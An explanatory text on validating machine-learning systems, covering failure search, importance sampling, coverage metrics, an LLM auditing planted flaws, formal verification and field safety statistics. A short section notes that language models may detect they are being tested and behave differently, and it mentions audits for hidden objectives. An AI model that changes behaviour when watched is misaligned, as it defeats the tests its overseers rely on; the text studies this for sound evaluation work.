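- **Failure probability estimation** means working out *P*_fail, the probability that a situation drawn at random from *p* leads to a failure.

*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification, failure probability estimation and then formal methods.

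Suppose the bank wants to falsify the claim that its network never approves a loan whose repayments exceed the applicant's whole income. If the network makes this mistake once in 50,000 applications, random testing will be slow to find it. A search program could instead start with an oversized request that the network refuses, with an estimated risk of, say, 0.60. The program makes small changes to the other inputs, keeps those that lower the estimate, and repeats until the estimate falls to 0.15 or below and the network approves the loan.

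The program needs a cost function, which measures how close a case is to failure. Here it is the estimated risk. For a system that keeps aircraft apart, it could be the shortest distance between two planes during a simulated flight. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a case where every small change leads further from failure, even though failures exist elsewhere. Simulated annealing, one of the methods in the survey, deals with this by sometimes accepting such a change.

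A driving test is harder to search than a loan application because events unfold over time. A pedestrian may step forward or a sensor may give a wrong reading at any moment, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the drive. Some programs therefore build the sequence step by step, using methods from route planning or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and here it is rewarded for making the car fail.

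One confirmed failure refutes the claim that the network never fails, though it may be unimportant if it involves an application that no customer would ever make. The most likely failure is a better guide to what the bank should fix first. It doesn't show how often the network fails, because a thousand unusual kinds of failure may together be more common than the most likely one.

### Estimating a small probability

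The simplest way to estimate *P*_fail is to draw cases at random and count the failures. At a true rate of one in 50,000, the bank would need about 5 million applications to see 100 failures, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 10 per cent of its value. A computer can run the loan network 5 million times quickly, but 5 million one-minute driving simulations would take more than nine years.

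Importance sampling requires fewer tests. The tester draws cases from another distribution, *q*, that makes failures more common, and then corrects for having done so. The estimate from *N* cases is

*P̂*_fail = (1/*N*) Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)] · **1**(*xᵢ* fails),

where **1**(*xᵢ* fails) is 1 if case *xᵢ* fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio *p*/*q* is the weight of a case. A case that *q* makes a thousand times more common than it is in real use counts for only a thousandth.

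Suppose one application in 1,000 asks for a loan whose repayments exceed the applicant's income. The bank draws 5,000 applications of this kind only, keeping their usual mixture, and the network approves 100 of them. Each of these applications is 1,000 times more common in the test than in real use, so its weight is 0.001. The estimate is

*P̂*_fail = (100 × 0.001) / 5,000 = 0.00002,

or one in 50,000. Its standard error is again about 10 per cent of its value, but the bank has used 5,000 applications instead of 5 million.

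The best possible *q* would produce only failures, each in proportion to its real likelihood. The estimate would then have no random error. But constructing this *q* requires knowing *P*_fail, the number the tester wants to estimate. Practical methods start with a rough *q* and improve it as they find more failures.

A poor choice of *q* can make the estimate badly wrong. If the tester draws oversized requests only from high earners, but all the network's failures involve low earners, the estimate is zero and nothing in the result reveals the mistake. If *q* includes low earners but makes them too rare, a single failure has a large weight and can change the estimate drastically. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a warning sign and describe methods that limit such errors by combining importance sampling with ordinary random draws.

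The estimate also depends on *p*. The bank should take the figure of one in 1,000 from all the applications it has received, because the loan records would give a much lower figure if its officers had refused most of the oversized requests.

### Coverage of a network's inside

If a search finds no failures, the tester must decide when to stop. One option is to measure how well the tests cover the space of possible inputs, for example by the size of the largest gap between them. This is impractical with twelve inputs, for the same reason that the bank cannot check every possible applicant.

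Programmers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run. This does not help with the loan network, because every application runs every line. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies an operation to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. The loan network has 400 neurons in its two layers. If 380 of them produce an output above a chosen threshold for at least one test application, the coverage is 95 per cent.

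The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen later variants. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others look for unusually high outputs or for combinations of neurons.

Most of the evidence suggests that tests with higher coverage don't find more faults, so high coverage gives little reassurance. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found either no significant correlation or a negative one. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared coverage with the share of adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to make the model fail) in a test set. None of the study's five main coverage measures had even a moderate positive correlation with that share. For a sixth measure, tried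 on 200 test sets of 1,000 images, the correlation was −0.54, so test sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults that test sets revealed and also found coverage to be a poor indicator.

One likely reason is that a neuron contributes to many different outputs, most of which may be correct. Activating it once therefore reveals little about the particular combinations that cause a failure, whereas running a faulty line of code often causes an error.

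The results for language models are similar. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage measures on several models built on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than inputs with random noise. The measures seemed to respond to new inputs whether or not the model got them wrong. Using coverage to guide the search for failures increased the number found by less than 5 per cent.

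Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues found that in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, model and task, it reflected how varied the test inputs were, so a tester could use it to notice that a test set is too narrow. Some evidence also suggests that searches guided by coverage find different faults from other searches. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, found that retraining a network on failures from a different kind of search did not fix the failures found by a coverage-guided search.

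Even a leading coverage measure can fall when tests are added. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one that depends on how much the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, which lowers the coverage score. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower it by up to 10.42 per cent.

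### A blinded audit with planted flaws

A testing method is easier to judge when somebody knows where the faults are. Researchers have played auditing games in which teams look for an objective hidden in a language model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) made a language model the auditor instead.

They used the records of 19,435 stroke patients from a trial in 36 countries. With the data on patients who joined earlier, they trained eight models to predict either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. The models were of four kinds, from logistic regression to neural networks. Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model and added one flaw to the output of each copy, which gave them 32 models, 24 of them flawed. There were three kinds of flaw:

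- Eight models underestimated the risk of a group of patients, such as women who had lost half their field of vision.
- Eight reversed the effect of a known risk factor, such as age.
- Eight had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary point, such as an age of 69.

The group and step flaws changed the log-odds by 1, which moves a risk of 50 per cent to 27 or 73 per cent.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could run calculations and request a model's predictions about invented patients, but it could not see inside the model. It was prompted to explain the model and list any problems of the three kinds, with no mention of planted flaws. Before the first run, Liu and Yang found that error messages from the tool could reveal the added flaw, and fixed this. They later checked all 1,219 calls to the tool and found no attempt to look inside it.

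Astra audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. The three runs on a model always gave the same result, so the fair count is 23 of 24 flawed models, with a 95 per cent interval from 80 to 99 per cent. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

Astra reported 1,132 problems in total, of which a program could check 1,089 against the models. The rules for this check were fixed in advance. For example, a reported step passed only if the model's average prediction jumped by at least 0.25 in log-odds at that point. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10 per cent of the reports to fail, but 60 per cent did.

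Most of the 655 failed reports described real problems. In 412 of them the problem was too small for the report to pass, and in 79 it affected only some patients. Liu and Yang could not find the problems described in the other 164, which make up 15 per cent of all the checkable reports. They chose these categories after seeing the results, so this breakdown is weaker evidence than the 60 per cent figure.

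Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. However, it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those runs the first problem listed was not in the model. A bank that did not know whether its model was flawed therefore could not simply trust the top item. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check every report against the model before a person reads it.

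A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the same job found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison with Astra is uneven, though, because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote the script and gave it a search procedure for each. They also gave it a list of established risk factors, which Astra had to supply for itself. The script used the same measurements as the check, with thresholds at least as strict, so its reports were almost certain to pass.

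Astra also had help, because the prompt named the three kinds of problem, so the study can't show what Astra would find without being told what kind of flaw to look for. For example, a model might ignore blood pressure in patients who had recently taken aspirin. The script could easily miss this flaw, which need not produce a step, a reversed risk factor or a group whose risk is too low on average. A trial with unannounced flaws would test whether a language model can notice such a problem. If it can't, a validator who already knows what to look for may be better off with a script, which is cheaper and found more in this study.

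### Queries compared with access to the weights

A vendor may let the bank query its model but refuse to disclose the weights. In Liu and Yang's audit, not having the weights made little difference to how well Astra could describe a model. They had it write a formula that imitated each model and measured the fit by R², where 1 is a perfect match. For the two clean neural networks, the average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone. They did not test whether the weights would have helped Astra find planted flaws in these models.

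Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), made that comparison on simulated patients. One network had learned from records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all three runs with the weights and in all three without them. It also recovered other planted relationships equally well either way, in networks with up to 38,401 weights, almost as many as the loan network has. Astra's success depended on being able to run calculations. When it had to read the weights without a calculator, its results were already unreliable at 3,457 weights.

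These were small networks with a few easily understood inputs, so the result may not extend to much larger models. An accurate description of a model may also be of limited use. In the stroke study, the formulas had a median of 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in at a glance, and many of the patterns in them were noise. Of the 601 unexpected relationships Astra listed from the clean models, only 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs.

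### When a model recognises a test

The loan network gives the same estimate for the same twelve numbers, whether they come from a tester or a customer. But a test for a language model often reads differently from an ordinary request, with a contrived situation, for example, or obvious placeholder names. The model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in real use. Developers discuss this problem in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Testers can make their prompts more realistic, but they cannot easily be sure they have removed every clue.

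## Mathematical proofs about trained networks

Testing the income clause on millions of pairs of applications does not establish that it always holds. A proof can cover every pair in a region at once, and nobody needs to understand the network to produce the proof. A program that has the weights calculates limits on what each neuron can output anywhere in the region. It uses each layer's limits to calculate the next layer's, until it has a limit on the final estimate.

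### An example by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can each be anything from 0 to 1. Its output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

ReLU is the loan network's operation of replacing negative numbers with zero. The claim is that *y* never exceeds 1.

The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest possible values at each step. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second does too, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim.

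The bound is weak because it allows both terms to be 1 at once, which cannot happen. Splitting the problem by the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ fixes this. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second term is zero and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ is smaller, the first term is zero and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so they prove the claim.

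The first attempt failed without giving a false result, because a calculated range may include outputs that the network can't produce but never leaves out one that it can. If the whole range satisfies the specification, so does the network. If it doesn't, the network might still satisfy it. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" because their ranges are too wide, but that they work well in practice.

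### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Intervals lose track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Linear bound propagation keeps some of this information by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(*z*) is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2. Using this line for both terms gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel out, and the claim follows without any splitting. In a deeper network, the program substitutes the lines for one layer into those for the next until it has a single linear formula in the inputs, whose largest value over a region is easy to calculate.

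Straight lines do not always give the exact answer. If the plus sign in the example becomes a minus, the output is always *x*₁ − *x*₂, but straight lines can prove only that it never exceeds *x*₁ − *x*₂ by more than 0.5. Splitting on the sign again gives the exact answer.

Branch and bound combines the two methods:

1. The program calculates linear bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property.
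2. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the property. If it finds one, the property is false.
3. If it finds none, it splits the region in two and starts again on each part. It can divide the range of an input, or treat a neuron's sum as positive in one part and negative in the other.

Each split makes the bounds tighter, because a ReLU whose sign is known is a straight line. The loan network has 400 neurons, so in the worst case there are 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations of signs, a 121-digit number. Good bounds usually settle large parts of the region early, but nobody can be sure of this in advance, so users set a time limit.

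The income clause compares two applications, so the bank would join two copies of its network into one. The joint network takes the usual twelve inputs and a second income, and outputs the second risk estimate minus the first. The property to prove is that this output is never above zero when the second income is higher. If the program proves it, no metamorphic test in that region can find a violation.

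### What current tools can prove

Researchers have compared verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, for 13 tools.

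The winner was α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds with branch and bound and had also won the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The winner's success rate of 94 per cent does not carry over to networks in general. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark with networks of about 4,000 parameters. The tool developers also voted on which benchmarks to include, and some benchmark designers had removed instances that were too easy. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

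| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What may vary | Proved by the winner | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel, slightly | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel, by varying amounts | 0 | 36 | 9 |
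| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | Positions and speeds of two aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins, remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Some sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | Numbers that represent a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The largest network, VGG16, is a well-known image classifier from 2014. The winner proved all 18 of its properties but left 77 of the 200 transformer instances unsettled, although those networks are about two thousand times smaller. One reason is that transformers multiply varying quantities together, and straight lines give only loose bounds on such products. Another is that the designers had removed the images that a basic method could verify easily.

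The designers had cut these transformers down to two or three layers to make verification feasible. The reduced transformers classify about 60 per cent of their test pictures correctly, whereas good models have exceeded 95 per cent on the same collection for years. A tool that can verify such small transformers is still far from being able to verify a practical one.

Memory is another limit. Standard programs for bound propagation must hold all the weights and the coefficients of the lines on one processor, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They spread this load over several processors by adapting techniques used to train large models.

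The size of the region matters as well as the size of the network. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the network must still recognise the object in front of a camera after the camera moves slightly. Ladner and colleagues give a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre as an example. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six, but proofs about such small movements would not reassure anyone who wanted to put the camera on a moving robot. The size of the region is a greater difficulty for the bank's income clause, which has to hold over a wide range of incomes and every combination of the other inputs.

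### Certified training

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on each example. Certified training also calculates bounds on the worst output that any permitted change to the example could cause, and adjusts the parameters to improve that worst case.

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the network gets right and that a tool proves it would still get right after any permitted change. Ladner and colleagues list six networks trained this way. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A change of 8/255 means each colour value in a picture, on a scale from 0 to 255, may rise or fall by up to 8. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 pictures per network.

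| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

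The normal CIFAR-10 network loses a lot of accuracy at 8/255. It classifies only 57.19 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and the tool could certify only 35.49 per cent of all the pictures. Timeouts explain little of this gap, because for most of the pictures in it, some permitted change does make the network fail.

At 2/255, the timeouts matter more. Pictures that time out count as uncertified, so the true figure could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent for the wide network and from 66.04 to 72.62 per cent for the normal one. The normal network has the higher certified accuracy, but because the ranges overlap, nobody knows which network is more robust.

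Even a high certified accuracy covers only the changes in the specification. A network that classifies an image correctly under every shift of up to 8 in the image's colour values may still fail when the object is partly hidden or the photograph is taken at dusk.

### Wrong answers from verification tools

Verification tools can have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, the winner had one, and Vibecheck had none.

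Counterexamples are easy to check, because the organisers only have to run the network on them. False claims of proof are much harder to catch, because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For this reason, one benchmark consists of artificial problems with known answers, and another contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. The winner's only error was on the second of these benchmarks.

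The other benchmarks lack this protection. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner, although it came tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The benchmark's designers had removed every picture for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that this version may not expose faulty tools. All 200 proofs may be correct, but ACT's score is only weak evidence that they are.

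Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many tools analyse the network in exact arithmetic, but a computer running it rounds each result to a limited number of digits. If an output is extremely close to the limit in the specification, the network can satisfy the property in exact arithmetic and violate it in use. Different computers may also round differently. Ladner and colleagues check all counterexamples on the same software, which makes their decisions repeatable but doesn't remove the problem.

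Proof certificates would reduce the need to trust the tools. A certificate is a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. For the two-input example, it would list the two cases and the inequalities that settle each one. In the case where *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, adding *x*₁ ≤ 1 to −*x*₂ ≤ 0 gives *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ 1. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region and that the sums are right. It does not use the complicated code that decided where to split or which lines to use, so a bug in that code could stop the tool from finding a proof but could not make the checker accept a false one.

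Researchers have built tools that produce certificates, and the competition's organisers hope to eventually require one for every claimed proof. A certificate cannot show that the specification was wrong, or that the bank is running a different version of the network from the one in the proof.

### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation requires the weights, which a vendor may keep secret, and becomes impractical for many large models. Randomised smoothing requires only the model's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described the best-known version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For an image classifier, it works as follows:

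1. Make thousands of copies of the picture and add random noise to each one. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on every copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Use the votes to calculate a number *p* such that the chance of this label on a noisy copy is almost certainly at least *p*.

If *p* is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change to the picture whose length is less than

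*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of the standard normal distribution lies. For example, if σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.977, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2 and *R* is about 1.

The formula works for any classifier because it depends on the noise. A small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. The share of votes for a label therefore cannot drop suddenly, even if the model behaves erratically on individual copies.

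Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a one in 1,000 chance that a guarantee was wrong. On ImageNet, they reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent for changes of length up to 0.5 (with colour values from 0 to 1). A change of that length could alter one colour value by half its range or, if spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical input picture, alter each by about a third of one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

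The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model, so relying on it means using the vote in practice and running the model many times for each answer. The noise also tends to lower accuracy. In the loan model, normally distributed noise makes little sense for a branch code.

Some verification tools now offer other statistical guarantees. NNV, which took part in the competition, can use conformal prediction to handle larger networks and inputs. The result holds with a stated probability, so unlike a proof, it can't rule out rare failures.

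### Useful specifications in aviation

Researchers often study pixel changes partly because they are easy to specify. The specification for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is important in its own right. Each of the system's 45 small networks takes five inputs: the distance and angle between two aircraft, their relative heading and their two speeds. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

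In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, an early verification tool, and wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can write such a rule because every input has a physical meaning and the dangerous situations are known. The rule covers a region of encounters, including ones that never occurred in a simulation.

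Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 instances. In the original experiments, instances took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter that an engineer can examine to decide whether the network or the property needs changing.

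The network's advice at one moment does not guarantee a safe flight, because the network gives new advice as the aircraft moves. A proof about the whole flight also needs a model of how the aircraft respond. The competition included a benchmark of this kind, cersyve, for simpler control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the system's state. The winner proved six of the benchmark's twelve instances and found counterexamples to the other six.

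The Collins benchmark comes from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment. Its three networks estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last from a series of sensor readings. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** the estimate must stay stable when between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5 to 40 per cent.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate must move in the right direction when readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent.
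- **If-then rules:** when the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

Seven tools settled all 62 instances, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The first two kinds of property apply only near readings picked at random from the test data. A proof near one set of readings does not cover a very different flight, so these results are less general than those for ACAS Xu.

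### What to specify for a language model

Suppose the bank adds a chatbot and requires it to admit that it is a machine whenever a customer asks. The rule is easy to state in English, but a specification must define which messages count as asking. Customers can ask in countless ways, including with spelling mistakes or in the middle of a complaint about a card.

Covering every possible text is impractical without more structure. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. A proof can instead use rules, such as a grammar, that describe a set of texts.

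*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* also argues against the alternative of limiting how fast the model's output can change anywhere to ensure that similar texts get similar answers. The calculated limits become looser with every layer, and a strict limit would stop the model from focusing sharply on one word, which some tasks require.

The safeNLP benchmark is an attempt to turn the rule about admitting to being a machine into properties that a tool can check. It starts with questions from people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and adds variants with typing errors, different words or different phrasing. Another model, Sentence-BERT, converts each variant into a list of numbers. The benchmark then uses the smallest box that contains all the variants of a question, and the property to prove is that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as such a question. Medical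 queries are treated the same way. The winning tool proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662.

These numbers are hard to interpret. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only the box, and a customer's new phrasing may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the classifier. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of a larger system, but the larger system would still need other evidence.

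In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest GPT-2, a full language model with 124 million parameters. They asked whether its most likely next token would stay the same if the numbers representing the input tokens changed slightly. They tried three sizes of change on 50 inputs and compared their certificates with a search for counterexamples.

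| Largest change to each number | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The certificates are not strict proofs because they rely on an estimate of how much the model's internal values can change. Zhang and colleagues obtained this estimate from 20 random changes, then doubled it for safety. In an earlier version they had multiplied it by 1.5, and an attack broke two of the certificates. They found no failures after raising the factor to 2, but a larger search might find some.

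The changes are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues found that 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. A certificate therefore doesn't cover a customer replacing even one word with another.

Proofs are more promising for narrow tasks with a limited set of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proposes choosing one behaviour and a finite set of inputs, and extracting the part of the transformer that appears to produce the behaviour. A program can then check precise claims about that part, for example that it gives results equivalent to those of the original transformer on every input in the set. For the bank's chatbot, somebody would still have to decide which messages belong in the set.

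## Records of models in use

Nobody can list in advance every message the bank's chatbot will receive, but once it is running, customers supply the messages. A record of use contains real cases under real conditions, which test sets and simulations only approximate. But serious failures are rare, so it can take a very long time before their absence is good evidence that the model is reliable.

### The zero-failure rule

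Suppose the loan network has handled *n* applications without once approving a loan whose repayments exceed the applicant's whole income. Write *p* for the true chance of this mistake on one application. If the applications are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record, the bank sets this chance to 5 per cent:

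(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The bank can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.6/*n*.

The bank needs about 150,000 applications without this mistake to support the claim that the network makes it less than once in 50,000 applications. If the mistake happens once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* and the bank needs about 237,000. After 20,000 applications without the mistake, the zero-failure rule puts the rate below 0.015 per cent, whereas Hoeffding's bound could only put it below about 1 per cent.

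The rule requires independent cases, an unchanged model and unchanged conditions. Somebody must also notice any failures, because the record will show none if nobody looks for them.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet, later Waymo's, then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

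Even a good fleet would probably fail this test. One that was exactly as safe as human drivers would expect three deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances for records that include failures:

| What the record must establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
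|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, from a record with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5 per cent better, detecting the improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish the cars' safety before the public began using them.

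### Failure rates too low to test

The problem is worse for aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Showing this with the zero-failure rule takes 30 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 3.4 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the time to 342 years.

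Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

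The other way is to run the tests faster than real life. This helps with a system that receives one input a day and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, for which Butler and Finelli estimate that testing would take 1.3 years. It does not help with flight controls, which already process ten or more inputs a second in normal use. The loan network is closer to the first kind of system, since it can process millions of applications quickly. However, Butler and Finelli point out that testers also need time to decide whether each answer is right. A program can spot repayments that exceed an income, but the bank must wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

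In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited a similar argument they had published in 1993 and found that it still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the results depended on how far people could trust the simulator and its oracle. They rejected a single numerical limit for all systems, because a nuclear reactor protection system with a few lines of code allows better evidence than a vast air traffic control system. They thought that when the evidence falls short, people can keep the system out of use, accept limited confidence in it, or set a less demanding requirement at first. They regarded the last choice as a political decision about acceptable risk.

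Developers can limit the risk by starting with a small deployment. After a million miles without a serious crash, the zero-failure rule gives a rate of at most three per million miles, so the next 100,000 miles should bring at most 0.3 serious crashes on average. If there are no serious crashes in those miles either, the developer can expand a little further. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes an argument by Bishop and colleagues that this practice, which they call confidence bootstrapping, is inevitable for self-driving cars.

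### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo runs a taxi service without drivers in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Human figure raised for unreported crashes? |
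|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | Yes |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | No |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | No |

The human figures come from police records, which are incomplete. The US road safety regulator estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, whereas Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82 per cent reduction, so the correction cannot explain much of Waymo's advantage.

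Waymo also weights the human crash figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It can't adjust for the time of day, since the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a difference in driving hours could bias the comparison either way.

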